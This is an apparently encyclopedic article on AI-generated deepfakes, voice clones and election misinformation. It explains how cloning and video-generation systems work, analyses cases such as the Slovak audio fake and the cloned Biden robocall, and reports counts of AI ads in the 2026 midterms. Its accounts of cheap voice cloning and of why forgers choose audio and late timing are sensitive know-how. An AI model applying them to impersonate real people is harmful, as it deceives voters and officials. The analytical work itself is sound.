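# AI-Generated Forgeries, Voice Clones and Misinformation: Their Threat to Democratic Processes and the Proposed Countermeasures

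## What AI-generated forgeries are and how they could harm a democracy

An AI-generated forgery is an image, recording, video or text that someone has made or altered with artificial intelligence and passes off as genuine. In politics, it usually shows a candidate or an official saying or doing something they never said or did. Political forgery and photo editing are much older than AI, but convincing forgeries used to require experts. Since the late 2010s, free programs have allowed people with no training to make them.

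The best-known kind of AI-generated forgery is the deepfake, a word that combines "deep learning", the technique behind it, and "fake". The name comes from a Reddit user who in November 2017 posted pornographic videos in which software had replaced the performers' faces with those of celebrities. Warnings about elections soon followed, but researchers still disagree about how far such material threatens elections and courts. Governments and companies have responded with software that tries to recognise fakes, hidden marks and signed records in files, visible labels, election laws and proposals for new rules of evidence.

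### Deception, satire and open campaign use

Synthetic media is the broad term for images, audio, video or text that AI made or substantially altered. A deepfake is a synthetic image, audio clip or video that realistically shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. A voice clone is synthetic speech that imitates a particular person's voice. Misinformation means false or misleading claims, whatever the intent, and becomes disinformation when someone spreads it to deceive. An influence operation is a coordinated, concealed effort by a state or group to shape opinion, with or without AI.

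The EU AI Act's definition of a deepfake, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, also covers realistic fakes of existing objects, places and events. It therefore includes a fake 2023 picture of a bombed Pentagon that set off a brief stock-market sell-off, although the picture impersonates nobody. Academic papers usually associate the term with bad intent. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) used a language model to help review 826 peer-reviewed papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. Of those, 94.7% included deceptive uses and only 16.7% included non-deceptive ones.

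That leaning matters because much political AI content hides nothing. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India around the 2024 elections there. Some were fact-checkers, journalists and officials; in India they also spoke to the consultants and influencers who make political content. They sorted portrayals of candidates by whether the use of AI was obvious and whether the portrayal flattered or attacked:

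| | AI use obvious | AI use hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering | "Soft fakes", such as a candidate's cloned voice singing | "Auth fakes", which the candidate authorised, such as a speech dubbed into other languages |
| Hostile | "Deep roasts", such as opposition leaders' faces in a Bollywood scene about failure | Deepfakes in a narrow sense, such as a speech altered to include a controversial statement |

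Soft fakes and deep roasts fool few people, but they can still persuade. One Indian consultant described making an image cartoonish on purpose so that viewers would know it was AI, and thought it still got the message across. Fear of defamation cases and of losing future work pushed creators to be open about using AI. Auth fakes are harder to judge because a voter who receives a greeting in a candidate's voice may wrongly think the candidate recorded it, even though the candidate endorses the words.

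Satire depends on the audience knowing that it is satire, and that knowledge can be lost as the work is shared. *Deepfakes at Face Value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) discusses fakes made for teaching, which someone may cut down and repost without the explanation; the fault then lies with the person who spreads the clip, not its maker. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines on the AI Act's disclosure duties cover artistic, satirical and fictional deepfakes separately from other deepfakes.

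An AI-generated ad is a political advertisement that a campaign or its supporters produced wholly or partly with generative AI, whether or not it deceives. According to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026), most earlier research looked at deceptive deepfakes and voter trust, and did not establish how much ordinary campaign material candidates produce with AI.

### How software makes a voice, a face or a scene

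The basic steps of voice cloning were in place by 2018, when *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a system built at Google from three neural networks. One of them, the speaker encoder, turns a few seconds of speech into an embedding, a list of 256 numbers that describes the voice and largely ignores the words. It was trained on 18,000 speakers to give similar embeddings for clips of the same person and dissimilar ones for clips of different people. Each embedding can be treated as an arrow of length 1, so the similarity of two voices *u* and *v* is the dot product *u·v*, which equals 1 when the arrows coincide and drops as they point further apart.

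A synthesizer then uses the embedding and the text to be spoken to produce a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The last network, the vocoder, turns the spectrogram into audio. The system can imitate people who are not in its training data, and it does not need a transcript of the sample.

These early clones sounded natural but only roughly resembled the real speakers. Listeners rated the resemblance on a five-point scale, and clones of speakers who were not in the training data averaged 3.28. Two genuine clips of the same person scored 4.67, and clips of two different people of the same gender scored 2.25.

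Newer systems keep the embedding and change much of the rest. The *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that clones a voice from three seconds of audio and speaks ten languages. It predicts short numerical codes for successive slices of sound instead of a spectrogram. The fastest version emits its first audio in about a tenth of a second, which is quick enough for a live conversation. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of speech and released it for anyone to download. *Confucius4-TTS* (2026) can reproduce a voice in a language other than the sample's, again without a transcript. Politicians have hours of recorded speech online, so a forger can easily find a sample to clone.

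*BabelFake* (2026), a collection of fakes for testing detectors, distinguishes three methods of face manipulation. Face swapping puts another person's face into a video and keeps the original head movements and expressions; some programs do this on a live webcam stream. Lip synchronisation changes only the mouth, redrawing it to match new speech. Portrait animation generates an entire facial performance from a still portrait. A forger who combines lip synchronisation with a voice clone can change the words in real footage of a speech.

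Text-to-video models need no footage of the event they depict. Many are diffusion models. In training, software gradually adds noise to real images, and the model learns to undo each step. To generate a new scene, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by a written description (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media*, 2026). *Kandinsky 6.0 Video* (2026), a free model from October, makes five-second clips with matching sound and lip movements from text, with or without a starting picture. It processes picture and sound in separate streams, which are linked in every block of the network to keep them in sync.

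Gazis and colleagues describe a shift from "evidence tampering" to "event fabrication". This shift makes debunking harder because a cloned voice or a generated scene has no original to compare it with. In 2018, by contrast, someone altered a real photograph of Emma González, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, so that González seemed to tear up the US Constitution instead of a shooting target. Many people believed it, but Chesney and Citron (2019) point out in *Deep Fakes* that the genuine picture was already in wide circulation and anyone could compare the two.

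### Five routes to harm

Forgeries could damage a democracy in at least five ways, and evidence for one of them is rarely evidence for another.

The most familiar fear is that voters will believe something false about a candidate and vote accordingly. Chesney and Citron were especially worried about what they called decisional chokepoints, short periods in which people make a choice they cannot take back. A fake released just before polling day may circulate without leaving the victim time to rebut it. Confirming such a harm requires showing that people saw the forgery, believed it, and were more likely to change their vote than similar people who never saw it. Showing that the forgery decided the election also requires evidence that it changed enough votes to alter the result.

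False information can also keep people from voting without changing their views. A forged call in an official's voice, or a chatbot with outdated rules, might send voters to the polls on the wrong day or keep them at home. This is probably the easiest harm to check, at least where officials record who voted. If the false message kept people from voting, turnout should be lower among those who received it than among comparable people who did not. Rejected ballots and reports of people arriving at closed polling stations would be weaker evidence.

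Other forgeries target candidates and officials themselves. Chesney and Citron foresaw blackmail, sabotage of reputations and sexual fakes, whose victims they expected to be mostly women. Such a fake could drive someone out of politics even if no voter ever saw it. Impersonators may also try to fool an official rather than the public. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (Raza, 2026) recounts a business precedent from 2024, in which an employee of the firm Arup authorised a $25 million transfer after a video call where every other participant was synthetic. These political harms would be confirmed if a candidate withdrew and gave a fake as the reason, or if an official acted on a false colleague's instructions. A higher rate of withdrawal among targeted candidates than among similar candidates who were not targeted would be better evidence than any single case. Kirkpatrick makes the moral argument that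 a forgery wrongs the person imitated even when it has no measurable effect, because the forger has usurped their authority over their own likeness.

A fourth danger is that people can dismiss genuine recordings as fake. Chesney and Citron coined the term liar's dividend for the advantage gained this way. They expected it to grow as the public learned more about deepfakes, because a wary audience is more willing to doubt everything. Kirkpatrick, summarising earlier philosophers, classes this as an epistemic harm, meaning a harm to what people know, because deepfakes add false beliefs and also take away true ones when recordings can no longer settle who is lying. Confirming the liar's dividend would require a recording that independent examination shows to be authentic, a politician who calls it fake, and an audience that believes it less after the denial. Later experiments test that last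 step. A wider loss of trust would show up as people accepting fewer genuine clips from one year to the next, whereas rejecting more fakes would only mean they had become better judges.

Lastly, courts and public officials may act on forged evidence. Such a forgery hardly needs to spread, since a judge or jury has to look at what the parties submit. Trials do have a safeguard called authentication, in which a party shows that an exhibit is what the party says it is. A verdict, arrest or official decision based on an exhibit later proved synthetic would confirm the harm. So would a case in which a court threw out a genuine recording because the other side called it fake. Any count of such cases will be too low, because an undetected forgery looks like ordinary evidence.

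### The 2019 warning, the 2024 forecasts and the sceptics

Chesney and Citron's article shaped much of the later debate. They argued that the ability to make deepfakes would soon reach amateurs because it depends on knowledge, which spreads, rather than on a scarce material like enriched uranium. Social media had also weakened editors' control over what reached a mass audience, and people tend to share what is new and negative. The article cites a study of 126,000 stories on Twitter, in which users were 70% more likely to retweet false news than accurate news. Since a fake released just before an election also leaves little time for rebuttal, they concluded that well-executed fakes were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". This forecast has no deadline, so an election year in which no fake changes a result does not refute it.

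More than half the world's population lived in countries with major elections in 2024, and commentators predicted a "deepfake deluge". According to Raza, the World Economic Forum ranked AI-driven misinformation as the leading global risk over the next two years. The deluge did not come. Daepp and colleagues report that attempts to convince people of invented events were limited compared with what researchers had expected, and Raza found no documented case in which a deepfake video decisively altered a result. The restriction to video matters because the most-cited candidate for a forgery that swayed a vote is an audio recording from Slovakia in 2023. The lack of a documented case also does not show that deepfake videos had no effect, since fact-checkers who expose a fake do not normally measure how many votes it changed.

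Some researchers had doubted the alarm from the start. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argued that demand limits the consumption of misinformation far more than supply does, since people have limited time to read however many false stories exist. Such stories were already free and plentiful, yet the average internet user saw very few. A small group of strong partisans and people with little trust in institutions accounted for most of the consumption.

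In their view, better quality would not change much either. Forgers had long had Photoshop, and most people get their news from a handful of mainstream outlets. People see so much more reliable news than misinformation that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as it increases the appeal of reliable news to tip the balance. Tailoring messages to each reader tends to have little persuasive effect, and generative AI does not make it cheaper to reach people, which is the expensive part. Simon and Altay later repeated the judgment for elections in particular in *Generative AI and elections*.

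The argument is strong against the fear of a flood of misinformation but much weaker against the other routes to harm. People can answer a phone call that gives the wrong election date without seeking out misinformation, and a sexual forgery can frighten a candidate even if only one person sees it. The chokepoint scenario needs only a single forgery that news media and rivals carry everywhere for two days, and average consumption over a year is a poor measure of that risk. On the liar's dividend, Simon and colleagues reply that politicians could dismiss real evidence as fake before AI existed, as Donald Trump did with the "Access Hollywood" tape, and that partisanship and prior trust decide whether it works. That is plausible, but whether realistic AI forgeries make the excuse more believable needs to be tested.

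The supply argument also has a gap. Indian campaign workers told Daepp and colleagues that they used ChatGPT to vary the wording of coordinated posts, because fact-checkers notice identical ones. Used this way, generated text makes an organised campaign look like many people who agree independently, so it does more than add to the volume of content that nobody reads. Simon and colleagues acknowledged other limits. Their evidence came mostly from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and they did not consider the errors that chatbots make when ordinary users ask them questions.

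### What each kind of evidence can show

A case report describes who made a particular forgery, how it spread and how people reacted. It can prove that a harm is possible, and for intimidation or forged evidence in court, a single well-documented case may be enough to establish the harm. But case reports can't show how often such harm occurs, because journalists pick striking cases and the most successful forgeries may go unnoticed. Raza warns that all public sources on deepfake harm have some reporting bias, and Daepp and colleagues found that incident trackers mix consensual and harmless material with malicious fakes.

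Counting forgeries gives a rate, but only for the material researchers can see, which usually excludes private messages. The rate also depends on the accuracy of the detector, the software that estimates whether AI made an image. Suppose 20 of 1,000 images are fake, and a detector catches 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the 980 genuine ones, or 49 images. The count would then be 67 fakes, more than three times the true number. Even an accurate count measures how common forgeries are, not how much they influence people. *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues, 2025) classed 5.9% of election-related images as deepfakes, but most of them were benign or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X.

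Experiments are the best way to find out whether a forgery changes minds. Researchers show it to a random half of the participants and something else to the other half, so any difference beyond chance comes from the forgery. Experiments don't show how many voters would see the forgery outside the study, or whether its effect would last until polling day. A forgery's effect on an election is its reach multiplied by its effect on the people who see it. If 2% of an electorate sees a fake and it changes the votes of 5% of those people, one vote in a thousand changes, which matters only in a very close race.

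Surveys record what people fear, whom they trust and what they remember seeing, but memory is an unreliable measure of how many people have seen deepfakes. Someone who reports having seen a political deepfake may have seen a parody or a genuine clip that a politician called fake, and someone fooled by a forgery will say they have seen none. Repeated surveys can track trust in recordings, news or elections over the years, but they cannot by themselves show how much of a fall in trust is due to deepfakes rather than to scandals, partisan attacks on the press or warnings about deepfakes.

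## Case reports: forgeries released close to a vote

Journalists and researchers most often cite election forgeries that appeared in the last three days before a vote. The first to attract worldwide attention appeared in Slovakia before the early parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. The main contenders were Smer, led by former prime minister Robert Fico, who promised to end military aid to Ukraine, and Progressive Slovakia, a liberal, pro-European party led by Michal Šimečka.

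### The Šimečka recording

Two days before the vote, a short video began to circulate in Slovakia. It showed a still picture of Šimečka and Monika Tódová, a well-known journalist at the newspaper Denník N, with audio in which they seemed to discuss manipulating the election. The sound was poor, so whoever made the clip had added subtitles.

*Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces how the file spread. It dates from the morning of 28 September. At 12:05 that day Štefan Harabin, a former head of the Supreme Court with pro-Kremlin views, forwarded it to his public Telegram channel from a private account called "Gabika Ha", and about 13,000 people saw it there. At around 15:00 the former MP Peter Marček posted it on two Facebook accounts, where it received about 50,000 views.

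Šimečka and Denník N both called the recording a fake. The police published a warning about AI forgeries roughly an hour after Marček's posts. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP, who had started work at 3:45, published their verdict shortly before ten that evening. They knew of no affordable and reliable detector for synthetic audio, so they consulted experts and pointed to passages with unnatural intonation. Facebook flagged the clip as false the same day.

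Nobody has publicly identified the maker. Kőváry Sólymos could trace the clip back only to the private account, and Harabin said he did not remember sharing anything like it. On the day the clip appeared, Russia's foreign intelligence service accused the United States of trying to rig the election for Progressive Slovakia. The head of the Slovak interior ministry's unit for hybrid threats saw similarities between the two stories but could not prove a connection. In a March 2024 update to *Deepfake Audio Clip Aims to Manipulate Voters and Discredit Journalist Monika Tódová* (2023), the group Women Press Freedom welcomed a Slovak prosecutor's decision to investigate.

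### Did it decide the Slovak election?

Smer won with 22.9% of the vote to Progressive Slovakia's 18.0%, and Fico became prime minister again. Within weeks, The Dial claimed in a subheading of *How to Deepfake an Election* (2023) that a digitally altered video had "swung" the election. This claim comes largely from the belief that Šimečka had been ahead. The Slovak Spectator reported that two exit polls on election night predicted a win for Progressive Slovakia. These polls asked people how they had just voted, after they had already had two days to hear the recording, so their answers would have reflected any change it made to their votes. The gap between the exit polls and the count is therefore evidence of a polling error. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, suggest that distrustful Fico supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters.

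Polls taken before the recording appeared are more useful. PolitPro's *Slovakia's Parliamentary Election* lists five final polls, two with Progressive Slovakia narrowly ahead and three with Smer ahead. The table compares their simple average with the result for the parties that moved most, and for Progressive Slovakia:

| Party | Average of five final polls | Result | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
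| Smer | 19.1% | 22.9% | +3.8 |
| Hlas (a moderate party that split from Smer) | 12.6% | 14.7% | +2.1 |
| Progressive Slovakia | 18.7% | 18.0% | −0.7 |
| Sme rodina (populist right) | 4.5% | 2.2% | −2.3 |
| Republika (far right) | 7.4% | 4.8% | −2.6 |

Progressive Slovakia, the party that the forgery attacked, did about as well as the polls had predicted, while Smer did much better and two parties on the right did worse. That looks more like a late movement of voters from smaller parties to Fico than a collapse in Šimečka's support. Two days after the vote, the Polish think tank OSW wrote in *Parliamentary elections in Slovakia* (2023) that Fico had won over potential Republika voters by increasingly presenting the election as a choice between Smer and Progressive Slovakia. The Slovak political scientist Gyárfášova (2024) likewise suggests in *Parliamentary election in Slovakia, 30 September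 2023* that Smer may have attracted some far-right voters with its more radical rhetoric.

The polls do not rule out an effect, however. Progressive Slovakia rose 2.6 points between the final two Ipsos surveys, according to Reuters, and might have finished higher without the recording. A story about liberals rigging the vote could also have pushed Republika supporters to back the strongest anti-liberal party, a shift that OSW explains without reference to the recording. *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* similarly asserts that the audio played a key role in galvanising disenchanted voters, but calls its analysis speculative because of a lack of data. Żarna (2024) also sees an effect on the result, but adds that its scale cannot be determined.

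The size of the clip's audience roughly limits how many votes it could have changed. AFP's fact-checker counted more than 100,000 views in total, and mentioned another 30,000 from one Instagram post. Smer beat its polls by about 113,000 votes. To account for that gain, the clip would have had to win the party a new vote for nearly every view, even though some people watched it more than once and others already supported Smer. Smer finished almost 148,000 votes ahead of Progressive Slovakia. Each voter who switched directly between the two parties would change that gap by two, so the clip would have had to convert about 74,000 Progressive Slovakia voters to put Smer first.

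A smaller effect could still have affected who governed. Fico's coalition had 79 of 150 seats, ten of them from the Slovak National Party, which cleared the 5% threshold by only about 19,000 votes. If the recording supplied those votes, it gave the coalition its majority. To do so, it would have had to win about one vote for every six or seven counted views, and the party did no better than its polls. The view count also leaves out chain emails and private messages. De Nadal and Jančárik stress that encrypted apps conceal much of what people share, and that evidence of low misinformation consumption in other wealthy countries may not apply to Slovakia, where trust in the news is very low.

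They mainly argue that other factors explain the election better. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, over half believed stories about election manipulation, and many felt a long-standing affinity with Russia. Smer and Republika had also campaigned on the danger of a rigged vote. Many people would have readily believed a recording that confirmed what they already thought, but for the same reason it could have changed fewer minds. Havlík, Lysek and colleagues (2024), in *Return of Illiberalism*, found that turnout rose more from 2020 in places with higher unemployment and fewer graduates, and fell somewhat in Bratislava, where Progressive Slovakia is strong. They attribute part of Smer's success to this mobilisation. Their comparison covers three years, so it cannot isolate the effect of anything that happened in the last two days before the vote.

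On this evidence, the recording probably did not decide who came first. It is not known whether it had a small effect, or whether a small effect would have been enough to secure the coalition.

### The cloned Biden voice in New Hampshire

Less than four months later, a political consultant named Steve Kramer sent New Hampshire voters a cloned voice of President Joe Biden. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone and broadcasting regulator, documents this forgery almost hour by hour, using emails, payment records and call logs that investigators obtained.

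At 8:57 a.m. on Saturday 20 January 2024, Kramer emailed a script to an acquaintance, a street magician from New Orleans. The magician made the audio with software from the company ElevenLabs, sent back two versions at 10:13 and received $150. In the recording, the fake Biden used one of the president's favourite words, "malarkey", and urged Democrats to "save" their vote for November instead of voting in Tuesday's presidential primary. Kramer also faked the caller ID to show the number of a former state party chair who was running a write-in campaign for Biden, because he expected voters to answer a call from a local number. By 7:12 p.m. on Sunday, the calling company had placed 9,581 calls to likely Democratic voters.

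The former party chair complained to the state attorney general's office at 9:11 the next morning. News outlets reported the fake before noon, and the White House confirmed that Biden had not recorded it. The New Hampshire Department of Justice announced its investigation the same day, according to its *Steven Kramer Charged with Voter Suppression Over AI-Generated President Biden Robocalls* (2024). On Tuesday Biden won as a write-in candidate by a margin several times the number of calls.

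In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for sending misleading caller ID with intent to defraud and cause harm. The offence concerns the false number, so it would also have applied if a human impressionist had recorded the message. By then the agency had also ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI voices. According to CyberScoop, FCC staff calculated the fine at $1,000 each for 3,000 of the calls, then doubled it because they considered the conduct egregious. Lingo Telecom, which carried calls for the campaign, agreed to pay $1 million.

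State prosecutors charged Kramer with 11 felony counts of voter suppression and 11 counts of impersonating a candidate. At his trial in June 2025, he admitted to being behind the calls and testified that he had wanted to warn the country about AI. As the Associated Press reported in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden on all charges* (2025), his lawyers argued that the voter suppression law did not apply because the primary, which the national party had not sanctioned, was a meaningless straw poll. They also argued that he had not impersonated a candidate, because Biden was not on the ballot and the message never gave his name. The jury acquitted Kramer on every count. He had earlier worked for Dean Phillips, one of Biden's rivals in the primary, but the Phillips campaign denied any involvement, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to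 creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025).

However, Kramer lost a civil case brought by three voters and the League of Women Voters, a civic group. He never appeared in court. A *Report and Recommendation* (2025) from the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire proposed $7,500 for each voter, and the judge entered judgment against Kramer, with a nationwide ban on similar calls. The League called the ruling a landmark, but it is probably less important as a precedent than that suggests, because the court had to accept the allegations of the only side that appeared, and the court's report left open whether private citizens can sue under the relevant section of the Voting Rights Act. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that by December 2025 Kramer was refusing to obey the civil order and had not paid the federal fine.

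The three voters who sued had all realised that the voice was not Biden's, and all of them voted. The court did not need proof that the calls had kept anyone from voting, because attempting to intimidate or coerce a voter is itself illegal. The New Hampshire case shows that a person with $150 and a calling service can send a forged recording of the president's voice to thousands of telephones in a weekend, but it provides no evidence that the calls reduced turnout.

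### False withdrawals and boycotts

Other forgeries have tried to reduce a candidate's vote by misinforming the candidate's supporters. Before Pakistan's general election in February 2024, synthetic recordings appeared to show the imprisoned former prime minister Imran Khan and other party leaders calling for a boycott, according to *Deepfakes, Democracy, and the Ethics of Synthetic Media*. Candidates backed by the party still won more seats than any other group.

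In Argentina, a fake video circulated on X on 17 May 2025, the evening before the city of Buenos Aires elected half of its legislature. The video appeared to show former president Mauricio Macri announcing that his party's leading candidate, Silvia Lospennato, had withdrawn, and asking people to vote for Manuel Adorni, the candidate of President Javier Milei's party. Macri and Lospennato denied the claim, and the city's electoral tribunal ordered X to remove the posts. Adorni came first with 30% of the vote, less than three points ahead of the Peronist candidate, and Lospennato finished third with 16%.

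On those numbers, a forgery could more easily have decided this election than the Slovak one. If the video had moved about three voters in a hundred from Lospennato to Adorni, it would have determined who came first. But the result would look the same if those voters had switched because Milei was popular or because they thought Lospennato could not win. First place also mattered less than it would in a presidential race, since the parties shared the seats in proportion to their votes.

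A fake news bulletin appeared on Facebook in the week of Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025. It copied the style of the public broadcaster RTÉ and showed Catherine Connolly, the favourite, announcing that she was leaving the race. Connolly denounced it, Meta took it down, and she won three days later with 63% of first-preference votes. The video may still have misled some voters, but the result does not show how many.

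A candidate can easily refute a false withdrawal by saying that the campaign continues. But it can do more harm per viewer than a false scandal, because loyal supporters may forgive or disbelieve a damaging recording but have little reason to vote for someone they believe has left the race. Similar forgeries also appear outside elections. *CivicBench* (Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues, 2026) mentions a fake video announcing the resignation of Moldova's president.

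### Romania's annulled vote was not a deepfake case

Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election on 6 December 2024, two days before the planned run-off. The far-right candidate Călin Georgescu had unexpectedly come first after campaigning largely on TikTok. Commentators sometimes list the election among those disrupted by AI, and the court referred in its ruling to the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence.

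The court relied on declassified intelligence reports, which described coordinated TikTok accounts and paid promotion by influencers, and on the finances of Georgescu's campaign, which had declared no spending. It did not rely on a forged recording. The judges concluded that undeclared funding and the exposure he received in breach of electoral law had distorted voters' choice and denied the other candidates equal opportunities, but they did not estimate how many votes this had changed. Even a perfect deepfake detector would not have prevented the hidden funding or the coordinated promotion.

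### Voice clones aimed at officials

Some forgers target officials rather than voters. In mid-June 2025, someone posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio opened an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. According to a State Department cable of 3 July, the impostor left AI-generated voice messages for at least two of them. Officials said the attempts had failed. The FBI had warned in May that impostors were using texts and cloned voices to pose as senior officials, often to get into their contacts' accounts.

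An earlier attempt, in September 2024, got further. Benjamin Cardin, then chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, joined a video call with someone who looked and sounded like Dmytro Kuleba, until recently Ukraine's foreign minister. Cardin grew suspicious when the caller asked politically charged questions, including whether he supported firing long-range missiles into Russia, and ended the call.

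In both cases the targets noticed something wrong. Successful impersonations are less likely to become public, because an official who gave information to someone posing as a colleague may never find out, and one who does has good reason to keep quiet.

### Why forgers choose sound and the last few days

Raza observes that the political forgeries that have plausibly affected an outcome were audio. One reason is that a sound recording has no lips, shadows or hands for sceptics to inspect. Poor quality also helps, because people expect a secretly recorded conversation to sound bad, and a telephone line removes much of the detail that might reveal a clone. People are also used to hearing voices by phone. Kramer's recording took his acquaintance little more than an hour to make, while a convincing video of Biden would have required more skill at the time.

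This advantage may be shrinking. The Argentine and Irish forgeries of 2025 were videos that imitated formats voters already trusted: a statement by a former president and a television bulletin. Audio's prominence in the earlier cases may partly reflect which tools were good enough in 2023 and early 2024.

The cases only partly support the usual explanation for the timing, which is that a late forgery leaves its victim no time to respond. AFP published its verdict about ten hours after the Slovak clip reached Harabin's channel, and the New Hampshire calls were national news by the following day. Both corrections came out before the polls opened, but the victims had no way to reach the same people the forgeries had reached. A fact-checker's label on Facebook does not appear when the clip circulates by chain email, and Slovakia's pre-election silence period, which restricts media discussion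 of the election in the last two days, made it harder for news outlets to spread the denial.

Waiting also has drawbacks for the forger, since a clip released late has less time to spread and many people have already decided how to vote. The tactic is most useful when the forger can send the message directly to chosen voters, as Kramer did, or when politicians with large followings share it. It is less useful where many people vote early.

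The effect of a forgery released just before a vote is very hard to measure. In Slovakia, the Ipsos survey ended on 25 September and the Focus survey reported in TASR's *Election23* (2023) ended on 26 September, so neither could capture the effect of a recording that appeared on the 28th. A poll on the 29th would still have mixed the recording's effect with the effects of everything else that happened that week. To separate them, researchers would need to know which voters had heard the recording, and view counts on Telegram and Facebook do not identify the viewers.

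New Hampshire is an exception because the calling company's logs show which numbers it dialled and the state records who voted. A researcher with access to both could compare turnout among the people Kramer's calls reached with turnout among similar Democrats the company never called.

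## Counts: how much AI-generated political content circulates and who makes it

Campaigns and their allies spent about $187 million on AI-generated ads before the US midterm elections of November 2026. For the 2024 elections, researchers detected less than $50,000. Both figures come from a running count by political scientists who track American election advertising, first published in May in the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* (2026). The researchers introduced this kind of analysis only in 2026, so they may have missed more in 2024, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of more than 3,000 times.

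### AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms

The project's staff followed news reports about AI-generated ads, searched for ads with an AI disclaimer, and watched for deepfakes on television, streaming services and the web. By September they were also looking for less conspicuous AI visuals in the ads they tracked. For the cost of showing each ad, they used estimates from AdImpact, which monitors political advertising. An ad counts in full even if AI played only a small part in it. The AI-generated part may be a candidate's likeness or just a handshake used in place of stock footage (Rogelberg, *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 2026).

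The table shows successive counts from the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) and *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). The last row shows the post-election total from Deck's *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

| Published | Ads found | Spending | From Republican sponsors | Without an AI disclaimer |
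|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 33 | $19.7 million | 70% of ads | 52% of ads |
| 4 September | 164 | just under $80 million | 80% of ads, 83% of spending | 69% of ads, 78% of spending |
| 15 October (to 11 October) | 220 | $137 million | 81% of ads, 88% of spending | over 70% of ads |
| 12 November | – | $187 million | 90% of ads | – |

The last Republican figure looks more like a share of spending than of ads. Raising the Republican share of ads from 81% to 90% in under a month would have taken about 200 new ads, all of them Republican.

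The rise in the share of ads without a disclaimer, from 52% to over 70%, doesn't prove that campaigns became less open during the year. In May the staff had only just begun to examine ads themselves, so their list leaned towards ads that journalists had written about or that announced their use of AI. Unlabelled ads are harder to find, and the staff probably added more of them as they caught up. Still, most of the known ads carried no disclaimer, and federal law did not require one.

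Despite these large sums, AI-generated ads were still a small part of the advertising. In late May they accounted for about 1% of the nearly $2 billion spent on congressional and governors' races. Even in October, spending on them for the whole election cycle was not much more than the $100 million spent on Ohio's Senate race in two weeks. The true share is higher, since the project misses ads in which the use of AI is not obvious.

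Travis Ridout, one of the project's directors, attributes the Republican lead to the party's friendlier view of AI. According to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026), AI allowed Republicans to make ads showing their opponents beside polarising Democrats such as Hillary Clinton. Dollar totals may slightly overstate the Republican lead, because Republicans relied more on outside groups and so paid more per ad.

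Many of the ads were not meant to fool anyone. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) mentions a Los Angeles mayoral candidate who appeared as Batman and a candidate for governor of California who appeared as a gladiator. The $187 million therefore measures how readily campaigns now use AI, and only a fraction of it paid for forgeries that viewers could mistake for real footage.

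### The ads against James Talarico

Some of the most prominent ads came from the Texas Senate race between the Democrat James Talarico and the Republican Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. *AI ads skewed Talarico's words and positions* (Tuquero, 2026) describes an online ad by Citizens for Sanity, a conservative non-profit, that drew millions of views. It showed Talarico in a dress like Julie Andrews's in "The Sound of Music", singing a parody of "My Favorite Things" about transgender children. Paxton's own campaign ran an ad in which an AI-generated Talarico wrote in a Bible with a crayon and delivered an invented monologue on God and gender. Talarico replied that he had tried to outlaw deepfakes "because they are misleading" and accused his opponents of lying.

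Hardly anyone could have mistaken the musical number for a real performance. The monologue is more troublesome because a viewer who knows the picture is synthetic may still assume the words fairly summarize what the candidate thinks.

Javaid's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) describes Talarico, who won, as one of the most deepfaked candidates of the midterms. But that win does not show that the ads had no effect on voters. Republicans lost heavily in November, and a candidate could gain six points from the national mood, lose two to an ad, and still win. The ads may also have helped Talarico by winning sympathy or publicity. Comparing Talarico with Democrats who faced no such ads would not settle the question, because parties spend most on attacking the opponents they fear most.

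Democrats and their allies accounted for only 27% of the $96 million spent on the race in the two weeks to 11 October, so Texans saw the AI-generated ads alongside many conventional attack ads. Only a randomised experiment could separate the effects of the two.

### AI in campaigns' websites, posts and emails

Campaigns publish far more than paid ads. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, by Anna-Maria Gueorguieva, Sarah Tran and Nic Weber of the University of Washington, covers campaign websites, posts on X and emails from US elections between 2023 and 2025. The researchers started with 12,977 candidates for offices from mayor to US senator, and found 8,171 campaign websites and 4,246 X accounts. After discarding very short texts, they had about 30,000 pieces of text and 105,000 images. They did not analyse video.

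Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 7.6% of the text samples as wholly or partly AI-generated: 8.2% of those from X, 7.5% of those from websites and 3.7% of the emails. It has a good record in independent tests but works less well on short posts. GPT-5.4-mini, a general AI model, flagged 6.1% of the images.

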